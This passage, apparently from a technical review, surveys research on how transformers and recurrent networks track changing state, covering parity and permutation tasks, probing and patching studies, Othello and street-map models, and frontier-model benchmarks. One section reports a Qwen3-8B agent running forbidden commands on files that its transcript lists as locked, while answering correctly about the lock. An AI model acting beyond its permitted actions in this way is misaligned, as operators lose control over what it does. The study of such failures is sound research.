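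A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data scored 100 percent in all 100 runs. For the transformers, Liu and colleagues tried several standard ways to make training more robust, as well as methods that concentrate attention on fewer positions. Concentrating attention cut the errors about tenfold, but no method eliminated them. The remaining errors are hard to predict, so a developer relying on a state-dependent safety rule has no obvious class of inputs to guard against.

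### Whether more data solves the problem

Every failure so far has involved inputs that were rare or absent in training. Developers might avoid such failures by training on every length and mixture that the model will be given, and Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data this would take. Their main task was to add a list of whole numbers modulo m, which has m possible states and is the same as parity when m = 2. They searched for the smallest training set with which a network could solve new lists from the same distribution almost perfectly. They counted a set as large enough if any one of 15 runs succeeded, so the results are optimistic for all the networks.

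The experiments used three forms of supervision. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals modulo m are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The training data contained either only the final 0, all five totals after the end of the list (chain of thought), or each total right beside its number. The table gives the smallest training sets that were sufficient for lists of 2 to 20 numbers. Dense-SSM is a simple recurrent network that multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the input.

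| What the training data shows | Task | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total only | Parity | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Running totals after the list | Parity | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| Running totals after the list | Modulo 5 | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| Running total beside each number | Parity | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total beside each number | Modulo 5 | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

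The transformer never learned parity at this length when it was trained only on final totals. It also failed when every list had exactly 20 bits, even though its largest training set contained nearly all of the roughly one million such lists.

Writing the totals after the list helps the transformer, because each total becomes input for the next step. It makes the task harder for recurrent networks, which read the whole list before writing the first total and so must recover every number from their hidden state. When each total is written beside its number, recurrent networks have the advantage because they only have to output their current state. Two lists can be enough to learn parity, partly because each supplies up to 20 labels and partly because only the best run counts.

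Tracking more states requires more data. When the totals came after the list and each list had at most ten numbers, the transformer needed 198 lists for m = 2, 1,100 for m = 5, 2,300 for m = 10 and 8,600 for m = 50.

Mixing lengths was also expensive. When every list had 30 numbers, the transformer needed only 34 of them to learn sums modulo 5 with written totals, compared with 1,700 when lengths ranged from 2 to 20. A network that had learned to add one number at a time could apply that step at any length, so short lists would help it with long ones. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor

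κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N_n is the size of the smallest training set for lists of exactly n numbers, and N_joint is the size of the smallest set for one network that handles all lengths up to L. A κ above 1 means that data from one length helps with other lengths. For the transformer with chain of thought, κ was 0.28, so separate networks for each length would together need only 28 percent as much data as one network for all of them. In the other two formats, the transformer's κ was about 1 or lower, while both recurrent networks had values far above 1. The S5 task showed the same pattern.

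The networks with high sharing factors were also the ones that worked on longer lists. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested every network on lists twice as long as the longest in its training, and scored the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No transformer scored above 0.04, even with written totals. The recurrent networks trained with totals beside the numbers nearly always scored 1, although the LSTM failed in some cases with 50 or more states.

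How far this answers the objection depends on whether the model writes out its steps. If it does, it needs relatively little data. For m = 5, raising the maximum length from 10 to 20 increases the requirement only from 1,100 to 1,700 lists, which is far less text than web training involves. The transformer that needed two million lists had to give each total immediately. More data is therefore a plausible remedy for a model that records every state and stays within the lengths it trained on, but it looks much less promising for a model that has to know the state without writing anything down.

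### The four levels at greater lengths

Addition and parity belong to the self-referential level. To compare all four levels of update, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences from its StateBench benchmark. The training sequences had 8 to 256 updates, and the test sequences had up to 64,000. Each sequence has four versions, one per level, with the same variables and updates at the same points, so a difference in scores should come from the kind of update.

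| Architecture | Write-once and overwrite | Self-referential | By reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position signals | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 updates | Fails beyond training lengths | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Transformer, rotary position signals | Learned, and holds to about ten times the training length | Fails beyond training lengths | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
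| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Perfect to 64,000 | Perfect to 64,000 | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 updates |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Perfect to 64,000 | Perfect to 64,000 | Learned, and holds to about ten times the training length |
| Hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet | Near-perfect to 64,000 | Near-perfect to 64,000 | Learned; holds longer if negative eigenvalues are allowed |

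The transformers' failure on write-once updates is surprising, because the whole write-once level is in C-RASP and should therefore generalize to any length. That guarantee assumes an idealized form of training, which these networks evidently did not achieve. The result in the second row may be the most relevant to agents, because many current language models use rotary signals, which encode the distance between two positions as an angle. Transformers with these signals tracked overwrites accurately, but only up to about 2,500 updates. That is still much better than the transformers in the addition experiments.

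Networks also made more errors on swap sequences with high sensitivity, where changing any one of many steps would alter the answer. Training on the least sensitive sequences first and working up made almost no difference. Only the transformer with rotary signals improved, and only slightly, at lengths it had trained on.

### Tracking variables through code

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text, which contains the current state only where someone happened to record it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) reproduces this situation with transcripts of interactive Python sessions. Most commands rearrange the values of five variables, which makes this the S5 task, and an occasional `print` reveals some of the values. The prints never reveal all five values at once, because a network could then ignore all the earlier commands.

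They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a transformer already trained on general text, on transcripts of 64 commands. When each command was a simple swap, accuracy fell quickly as the gap between prints grew from one command to four. When a command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

They also trained three networks with 280 million parameters from scratch, on 15,000 transcripts with at most 64 commands and at most eight commands between prints. One was a transformer, and the other two were versions of DeltaNet, one with negative eigenvalues and one without. DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the factor that makes old contents fade. The version with negative eigenvalues learned the task in all five runs and remained reliable on transcripts twice as long, with prints twice as far apart. The transformer and the other DeltaNet did not learn to track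 the variables. Given how much more data transformers needed in the addition experiments, 15,000 transcripts may have been too few for the transformer.

### Written states and looped layers

Training a transformer to write out the state after each update requires little or no change to the network. In 2022, Liu and colleagues combined written states with a recency bias, which weakens attention to positions further back. The resulting transformers kept perfect accuracy on parity when sequences were longer than those in training or had a different proportion of ones.

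This result differs from that of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers also wrote every running total but scored at chance at twice the training length, probably because the networks find their next input differently. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' format, each total comes about n tokens after the number it depends on, where n is the length of the list. When the list doubles in length, the network has to attend over a distance it wasn't trained on. A recency bias favors nearby tokens, including the newest state. Writing out steps therefore seems to extend to longer inputs only if the network can still locate the latest state and the next update. This is harder in an agent's transcript, with its long command outputs, than in a list of bits.

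Another remedy gives the transformer more sequential computation without having it write anything out. A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the problem while its number of parameters stays the same. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this on a task in which five people swap colored balls. The networks trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps and learned only from the final arrangement. The looped networks ran the block once for each swap. The table shows how often a network got all five balls right.

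| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| 12 separate layers, twice as wide | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 looped layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 looped layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The seven-layer network and the single looped layer use about the same amount of computation on the training problems, so the gain must come from reusing the same layer. But with 40 to 80 swaps, every network was right in less than 1 percent of cases.

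Running more loops at test time helped a little. On problems with 20 to 40 swaps, one looped model's score rose from 20.0 to 29.4 percent when it ran 25 percent more loops than there were swaps, but only to 24.4 percent when it ran three times as many loops as swaps. If each loop carried out exactly one swap, extra loops would not help, so Jung and colleagues think the loops gradually refine an answer.

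The good results also depended on giving each swap as a single token, with no position signals. When the swaps came as short sentences, the one-layer looped network without position signals failed to learn even the training problems. With ordinary position signals, it solved all the training problems but only 0.3 percent of problems with 11 to 19 swaps. This weakens the case for using looping to improve state tracking in agents, whose updates arrive as sentences, code and command output. A real transcript also doesn't list how many updates it contains, so something else would have to set the number of loops.

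### Where recurrent networks fail

Recurrent layers have weaknesses too, despite their results in the experiments so far. One is that, like transformers, they may not learn a solution they can represent. Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026), in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, trained several recurrent designs to track three, four or five items. With 100,000 sequences of the S5 task, the LSTM was perfect, but Mamba2 reached only 26 percent and DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues 14 percent.

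DeltaNet's poor result seems to conflict with its success on Python transcripts. One probable reason for the difference is that a DeltaNet layer makes only one update per token. That update can exchange two stored values, but an arbitrary rearrangement of five items can take four exchanges. Python code spreads the rearrangement over several tokens, whereas this task gave it as a single token. DeltaProduct, a variant that can make four such updates per token, also scored 14 percent, though it solved the task when given much more data.

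Dubinin and colleagues designed a network that divides its hidden state into small blocks and lets the numbers within each block mix freely. With blocks of five, it solved every version of the task, including one with only 250 sequences of three items, on which the LSTM scored 32 percent. The right structure can greatly reduce the data a network needs, but choosing it requires knowing what kind of state the network will have to track.

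Recurrent networks are also weak at exact recall, because they have to fit everything they may need later into a hidden state of fixed size. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) explains that with a long text, many stored associations share this space and interfere with one another. This matters for agents, which often need to recall a file path or an account number character by character. Hybrid networks are designed to have both abilities, using attention to look things up and recurrent layers to keep a running state. Their StateBench results suggest that this combination weakens state tracking only slightly.

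The third weakness appears when the input does not show exactly what an update did. A program may branch on a random number, or a command may have failed without an error message. The network then needs to keep a probability for each possible state. Siems and colleagues show that this is a problem for layers whose update is linear in the hidden state, such as DeltaNet.

Suppose a program is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. A hidden event moves it to state 1 with probability one half and otherwise leaves it where it is, and then a printed message rules out state 1. The correct probabilities for states 2 and 3 are again one half each. To get them, the network must rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which requires a division that a linear update cannot do. Without rescaling, the stored values halve each time this sequence repeats. After 30 repetitions they are below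 one billionth, and eventually the computer rounds them to zero.

Frequent messages that reveal the full state would prevent this by resetting the stored values. Siems and colleagues examined two natural ways to store the probabilities, so their argument does not rule out every linear design. An LSTM's update is nonlinear and could include the rescaling, but LSTMs are slow to train on long texts.

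### From synthetic sequences to web text

In all these experiments except the one with Qwen3, the network trained only on the task. The results might therefore understate or overstate how well a model can track state after training on a large part of the web. StateBench allows a direct comparison, because *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* also tested same-sized networks that had trained on web text.

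The networks trained on web text did worse than those trained directly on the task. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues was perfect on overwrites after direct training, but after web training its accuracy fell as inputs got longer, to about 50 percent on the longest. On swaps, all the web-trained networks, including two with seven billion parameters, scored at chance at every length. These scores are for whichever of the six wordings suited each model best. Results from direct training are therefore better evidence of what an architecture can learn than of what it will learn from ordinary text.

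Dubinin and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained language models with about 210 million parameters on web text and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The LSTM, which solves the S5 task, had the worst perplexity at 31.6, while DeltaNet had the best at 16.6. DeltaProduct, the better state tracker of the two DeltaNet variants, was slightly worse at 17.2. They conclude that predicting web text mostly requires learning local patterns and retrieving earlier material, and that few tokens depend on a tracked state. They infer this from the scores and did not count such tokens. If they are right, a model can become very good at predicting text with little training in state tracking.

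There are also reasons to expect large models to do better. They are thousands of times bigger than most of the networks in these experiments, their training includes a lot of program code, and developers train many of them specifically to reason in writing. The error rates in this section therefore cannot be used as estimates for a commercial model. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to running code or to records of an agent's interactions.

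The comparisons between architectures are more informative, because each network in a comparison had the same task and usually the same data. The finding that networks with near-perfect scores on familiar sequences can still depend on the number of ones or the distance to the last write is also more informative. Anyone can check a large model for similar shortcuts by holding the rule fixed and varying the length, the mixture of updates and the wording. The Qwen3 experiment comes closest to connecting the small-model results to large models, since its model had already learned from general text but still needed a `print` after nearly every swap.

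## What is found inside trained models

In the parity experiments, the networks' errors matched those of a network that counts ones, but different computations can produce the same errors. To tell these computations apart, researchers look at a network's activity while it processes an input. This activity forms a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer.

### Probing and patching

To decode a state, researchers train a probe on the vectors that many inputs produce at one position and layer, then test it on new inputs. Most probes are linear, so they can only weight and add the numbers in the vector. A more powerful probe might compute the state from a record of the updates in the vector, so its success would be little evidence that the network had computed the state.

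For patching, researchers take two inputs with different answers, such as two lists of room swaps that differ only in the first swap. They run the network on the second list, overwrite some of its vectors with those from the first, and measure how far the output moves toward the first answer:

recovered share = (d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second)

Here d is the log-probability of the first answer minus that of the second. A share of 1 means the overwritten vectors fully restore the first answer, and 0 means they have no effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the result can depend on the choice of inputs and measure, so patching shows a causal contribution in a particular setup rather than a model's whole algorithm.

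### Two ways to track rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied both tools to small language models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, the study behind MIT's account of tree-like shortcuts. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of either three or five items, and trained the models on 90 percent of them. The models had to give the arrangement after every step. Most experiments used GPT-2 or Pythia, another family of small transformers, with or without earlier training on general text.

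Before looking inside the models, they listed four methods that a transformer could use and worked out the pattern each would leave.

| Method | What a probe should find | Stretch from the start that patching must cover to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one more update per layer | Share of states decoded grows steadily with depth | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel: a fixed number of layers (three items only) | All states decoded from a certain layer on | Any stretch works up to that layer, and none after it |
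| Associative: combine neighboring updates in pairs | Share of states decoded doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative: find the parity first, then combine in pairs | Parity decoded early, full state as in the associative method | Doubles with each layer, but the parity stops responding early |

The last method relies on the fact that the number of swaps needed to make a given rearrangement is always even or always odd, however the swaps are done. A network can find the parity of the final arrangement in a few layers by counting the odd rearrangements, and this rules out half of the possible answers. It then finds the right one among the other half by combining updates in pairs.

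The trained models showed either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential method, nor of the parallel one, even with three items. In the parity-associative models, some attention heads in early layers attended almost only to odd rearrangements. The associative models had no such heads, and their attention formed a rough tree.

Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different methods. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative method and the parity-associative method. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already trained on general text and the parity-associative method if they had not. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. Training a model on parity alone first reliably led it to learn the parity-associative method.

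The parity-associative models generalized worse to longer sequences. In one experiment, two associative and three parity-associative GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect at 25 steps, but only the associative models could then extend what they had learned to 50. On sequences too long for them, parity-associative models began to get the arrangement wrong while still getting the parity right. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the second stage of the parity-associative method is brittle and may rely partly on memorization.

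The associative method is exact, so finding it in a model is no reason to expect errors, but models that learn it can still fail on longer inputs. The main Pythia model's 12 layers could in principle combine 4,096 updates in pairs, yet even the associative models' accuracy dropped steeply soon after the training length of 100, so the limit must come from what the models learned rather than their depth.

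Each method necessarily produces its pattern, but finding the pattern does not prove that a model uses the method. It is also unclear how far the results extend to ordinary language. When the instructions were sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3", the Pythia model pretrained on text showed the parity-associative pattern, the reverse of the usual tendency.

### A street map with impossible streets

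In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on driving directions between intersections in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on near-shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and a third on random walks.

Between 96 and 99 percent of the models' routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a linear probe could decode the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases.

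A test of single turns can miss a lot, however. Imagine a game in which players fill seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without keeping any record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore devised two tests that look further ahead:

- *Compression* takes two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both. They sampled 30 continuations, and a single mismatch counted as a failure.
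- *Distinction* takes routes that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of continuations possible from only one of them that the model correctly allows after that one and rejects after the other.

They also forced detours. At each turn, there was a set probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
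|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first model's result at the 1 percent detour rate suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. Its training trips averaged about 38 turns, so roughly two thirds of trips would have had no detour, and about the same share succeeded.

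The researchers collected 6,400 routes from each model and mapped the streets those routes would require. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional slips do not explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the models' error rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

The random-walk model also had an impossible map and failed half of the compression tests, yet it handled detours well, so an incoherent map is a poor predictor of failure on detours. Distinction scores and the training data were better predictors. Random walks include many wrong turns, while shortest-route training data contains no trips that continue after one.

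### The board inside Othello models

The best-known evidence that a transformer can represent a state comes from Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the names of the squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, the error rate on ordinary games was 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorized games.

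A two-layer probe decoded the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity until the probe decoded one disc as the other color. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which is evidence that it uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

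Linear probes at first had error rates above 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the errors to the labels, which marked each disc as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With labels of this kind, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the state in the wrong form.

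*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research post, disputes earlier explanations of how the network works out the board state. It presents evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. One commenter replied that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a network can compute a real board representation with local rules and then use it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then finds the legal moves. The network cannot be replaying the game move by move, since a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works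 even on a one-layer model. The network therefore computes the board with a shortcut, which is very accurate on ordinary games.

How well the model handles unusual games depends on its training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested the original model and a second one trained on about 110,000 championship games. The first scored 0.98 on compression and finished at least 96 percent of games legally, however often the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones. The championship model scored 0 on compression. It finished every game legally when the researchers replaced none of its moves, but only 5 percent when they replaced one move in ten at random. Expert games, like shortest routes, include few of the situations that follow an unusual move.

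### States that a model merges

A model may also keep only the parts of the state that affect its next prediction. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained models 100 new tasks. For each task, they assigned every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 labeled sequences. A model that relies on the state should give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different states. They scored each property so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

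On a line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. On Othello openings, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not made the transformer better at using the board state for new tasks.

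The models tended to merge different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. They also trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

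These scores measure how a model adapts to a new task, so a low score does not imply errors on the original task. But they correlated with performance on other new tasks, such as judging which player has more discs. Merging states is a concern for safety rules because two situations, such as a folder with a test database and one with a live database, can allow the same commands but differ in what those commands destroy. These studies did not test whether language models merge such cases.

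### Larger language models

The Othello and street-direction networks were trained only on those narrow tasks. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied general language models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

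At the last word before the answer, probes detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy (chance was 50 percent). Probes for which box held each object stayed below 30 percent (chance was about 12 percent). The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either. The models therefore seem to gather the relevant information about one box, in parallel, once the question is clear, rather than keep a running record of all the boxes.

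To handle removals, models use a tag that lowers the chance of naming the removed object. Probes detected this tag at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not change whether the object was listed. The model therefore used the tag at the object's name, even though that tag was harder to decode.

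A tag on the object alone amounts to removing that object from every box. This shortcut always gives the right answer in the original test because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
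|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected between 24 and 74 percent of these errors, depending on the model and situation. This is the clearest case so far of researchers finding a shortcut inside a language model and using it to predict errors that an existing test had missed. The situations are also ordinary for an agent, since many folders contain a file called `config.json`. The exact rates are not reliable estimates for current agents, because the models tested are older and had to answer without writing out any steps, and the larger one already did much better.

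In their file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi had Qwen3-8B answer whether a file was locked without visible reasoning, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured how often this comparison ranked a locked file above an unlocked one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 for files whose last stated value was still current, but 0.28 after an odd number of toggles, so the model usually favored the outdated value. Linear probes of internal activations also became less reliable after toggles, though they did not consistently favor the old value.

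Most of the forbidden commands had a different cause. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 log-file violations involved files that the transcript plainly listed as locked and that nothing had toggled since. The model's answers about the lock were almost always right in these cases.

Patching suggests why an agent can correctly answer whether a file is locked and still act unsafely. The answer depended mostly on activity at the words of the question. The command depended much more on activity in the earlier transcript, where patching recovered up to 57 percent of the difference between a locked and an unlocked file. An operator who checks an agent by asking it about the state may therefore get a correct answer from a computation that has little effect on what the agent does next.

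## How large language models do on long state-tracking tests

Commercial models are much larger than the networks whose internals researchers have examined, and most reason in writing before they answer. Two studies from November 2026 tested such models on long sequences of updates, and their results seem to conflict. On StateBench, the accuracy of four frontier models fell to near zero on the two harder levels of update. On Lee's room-swap documents, three frontier models correctly named every person's room after 1,000 swaps.

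### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* first tested open models trained on ordinary text, without special training on the task. The largest were two seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. They chose among five possible final states, so chance accuracy was 20 percent.

Both the transformer and the hybrid did well on write-once updates and got about 90 percent of overwrite problems right. Their accuracy on overwrites began to fall within 8,000 tokens, the length limit for most of their training texts, and dropped noticeably beyond it. On swaps, both scored at chance, even though the hybrid's recurrent layers can represent the task.

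These are each model's best scores across the six wordings. Like the smaller models, the two Olmo models handled longer sequences when the updates were "magic numbers" in an essay than when they were spreadsheet instructions. The magic-number wording comes from RULER, a test of recall from long texts. Training data may have included more text of that kind, but the paper does not test this. An agent cannot choose the wording of its transcript, so its accuracy on a given job may be well below its best score.

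The four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems, which is reassuring for the use of agents that mostly need to find the latest value of something. On self-referential and by-reference problems, accuracy fell with length and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero because a problem can have up to 16 variables.

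The paper does not report the frontier models' reasoning effort or output limit, whether they could run code, or how many problems each one attempted. A score near zero could therefore mean that a model lost track of the variables, stopped reasoning too soon, or reached its output limit before answering.

### A thousand room swaps

Lee generated documents in Korean that place five people in five rooms and then list 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, one per line. There were five documents of each length, and Lee counted a document as solved only if the model got all five rooms right. Lee asked the models not to run code or use tools. Lee also tried a method in which the model only reads the swaps and a separate program applies them. The table shows the results for 1,000 swaps.

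| Model | Solved by reasoning alone | Solved with a separate program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 carbon-high | 4 of 5 | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 xhigh | 1 of 5 | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
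| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the models that solved no documents did little or no better than random guessing, which would put one person in the right room on average. Terra placed 1.2 people correctly, Luna 0.8 and Qwen 0.6. All three would have done better by ignoring the swaps and repeating the starting rooms, which gets 1.4 people right on average and solves the one document in which everybody ends up back where they started. Nemotron's zero is less informative because the model reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document.

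The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Sonnet's median was 3,092 for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 per swap at every length, as one would expect from a model that works through the swaps in writing. GPT-6.1 Sol used only 16 tokens per swap on the longest documents. Opus used about 25,000 tokens on each of those documents, which took almost three minutes and cost $0.58.

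Older models failed much sooner. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, and found that accuracy without tools dropped below 50 percent at a depth of 19 to 31 steps. Progress since then accounts for only part of the difference, because their test was also harder. The models had to search for a series of moves that would reach a target, rather than follow a given series.

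### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies tested different models. Only Opus 5.5 and Luna were tested in both, and Luna failed both tests, so Opus is the only model whose results conflict. GPT-6 Sol did badly on StateBench, but the versions that did well on the room swaps were 6.1 and 6.2. The studies also used different Gemini models.

Lee also ran Opus, Sol and Luna on StateBench problems, using the benchmark's own prompt and answer parser and an output limit of 16,384 tokens. Lee then reran Sol and Luna with high reasoning effort and four times the output limit. Each figure in the table is out of 30 problems unless it gives another total.

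| Model | Level and length in tokens | Correct | Hit the limit | Correct among finished answers | Correct with higher limit and effort | Correct with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Self-referential, 32,000 | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | Not tested | 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | By reference, 32,000 | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | Not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Self-referential, 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 4 | 25 |
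| GPT-6 Sol | By reference, 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Self-referential, 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | By reference, 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 2 | 24 |

Opus was right every time it finished a self-referential problem, so the output limit explains all of its errors there. With the same limit, it probably would not have scored perfectly on the room swaps, which took about 25,000 tokens per document. It finished only six by-reference problems, which is too few to judge. Nobody has published a run of Opus on these problems with a higher limit, and the limit in the original StateBench run is unknown. An output limit likely explains Opus's poor original score, but this has not been confirmed.

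Sol and Luna rarely hit the limit, and they still failed with more room and a higher effort setting, which largely rules out the reasoning budget as the cause of their failures. With a code tool, all three models solved at least 24 of 30 (last column), which suggests that the frontier models in the original study had no code tool or did not use it.

Output limits have distorted other tests too. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model with a limit of 512 tokens got 99 percent of school math problems right when it finished within the limit and 32 percent when it did not. In *WMIP* (2026), a test of tracking several quantities through successive updates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of tokens on all 140 problems of varying length. Overall accuracy in that test fell from 44.4 percent after three updates to 0.8 percent after 100, but truncation does not account for the decline, because most answers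 to the longest problems were complete and wrong.

Length does not explain the disagreement. Lee's reported costs imply that a document with 1,000 swaps is about 25,000 tokens long, well within the range where StateBench scores collapsed. Other work also suggests that length alone need not make a model fail. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models sequential tasks such as running a four-state machine on a long list of inputs. In seven of nine measurements, accuracy had not collapsed by the longest input, and in the other two it held until nearly 300 steps.

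The mix of updates may matter, but nobody has tested it separately. Lee's documents have five people and one line per swap. StateBench's by-reference problems have between 2 and 16 variables, and each swap takes three lines because it goes through a temporary variable, which gives a model more chances to misread something. StateBench also mixes in up to 64 overwrites, which can make a problem easier by wiping out earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, someone would have to change one feature at a time while keeping the model and the output limit fixed.

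Scoring is an unlikely explanation, since both studies ask for the whole final state. Sample size matters more, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a model that solves five of five documents could still have a true success rate as low as 55 percent, and one that solves none could have a rate as high as 45 percent. The room-swap results are enough to tell Sonnet apart from Luna, but not from GPT-6.2 Sol. Lee also did not give versions 6 and 6.1 of Sol the same test, so it is unclear whether 6.1 is better at tracking or just had an easier task.

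### Answers with and without written steps

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) measured how much models depend on writing out intermediate states. In each problem, four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to follow between 2 and 24 swaps. Xin tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 300 problems of each length. There are 24 possible arrangements, so random guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time.

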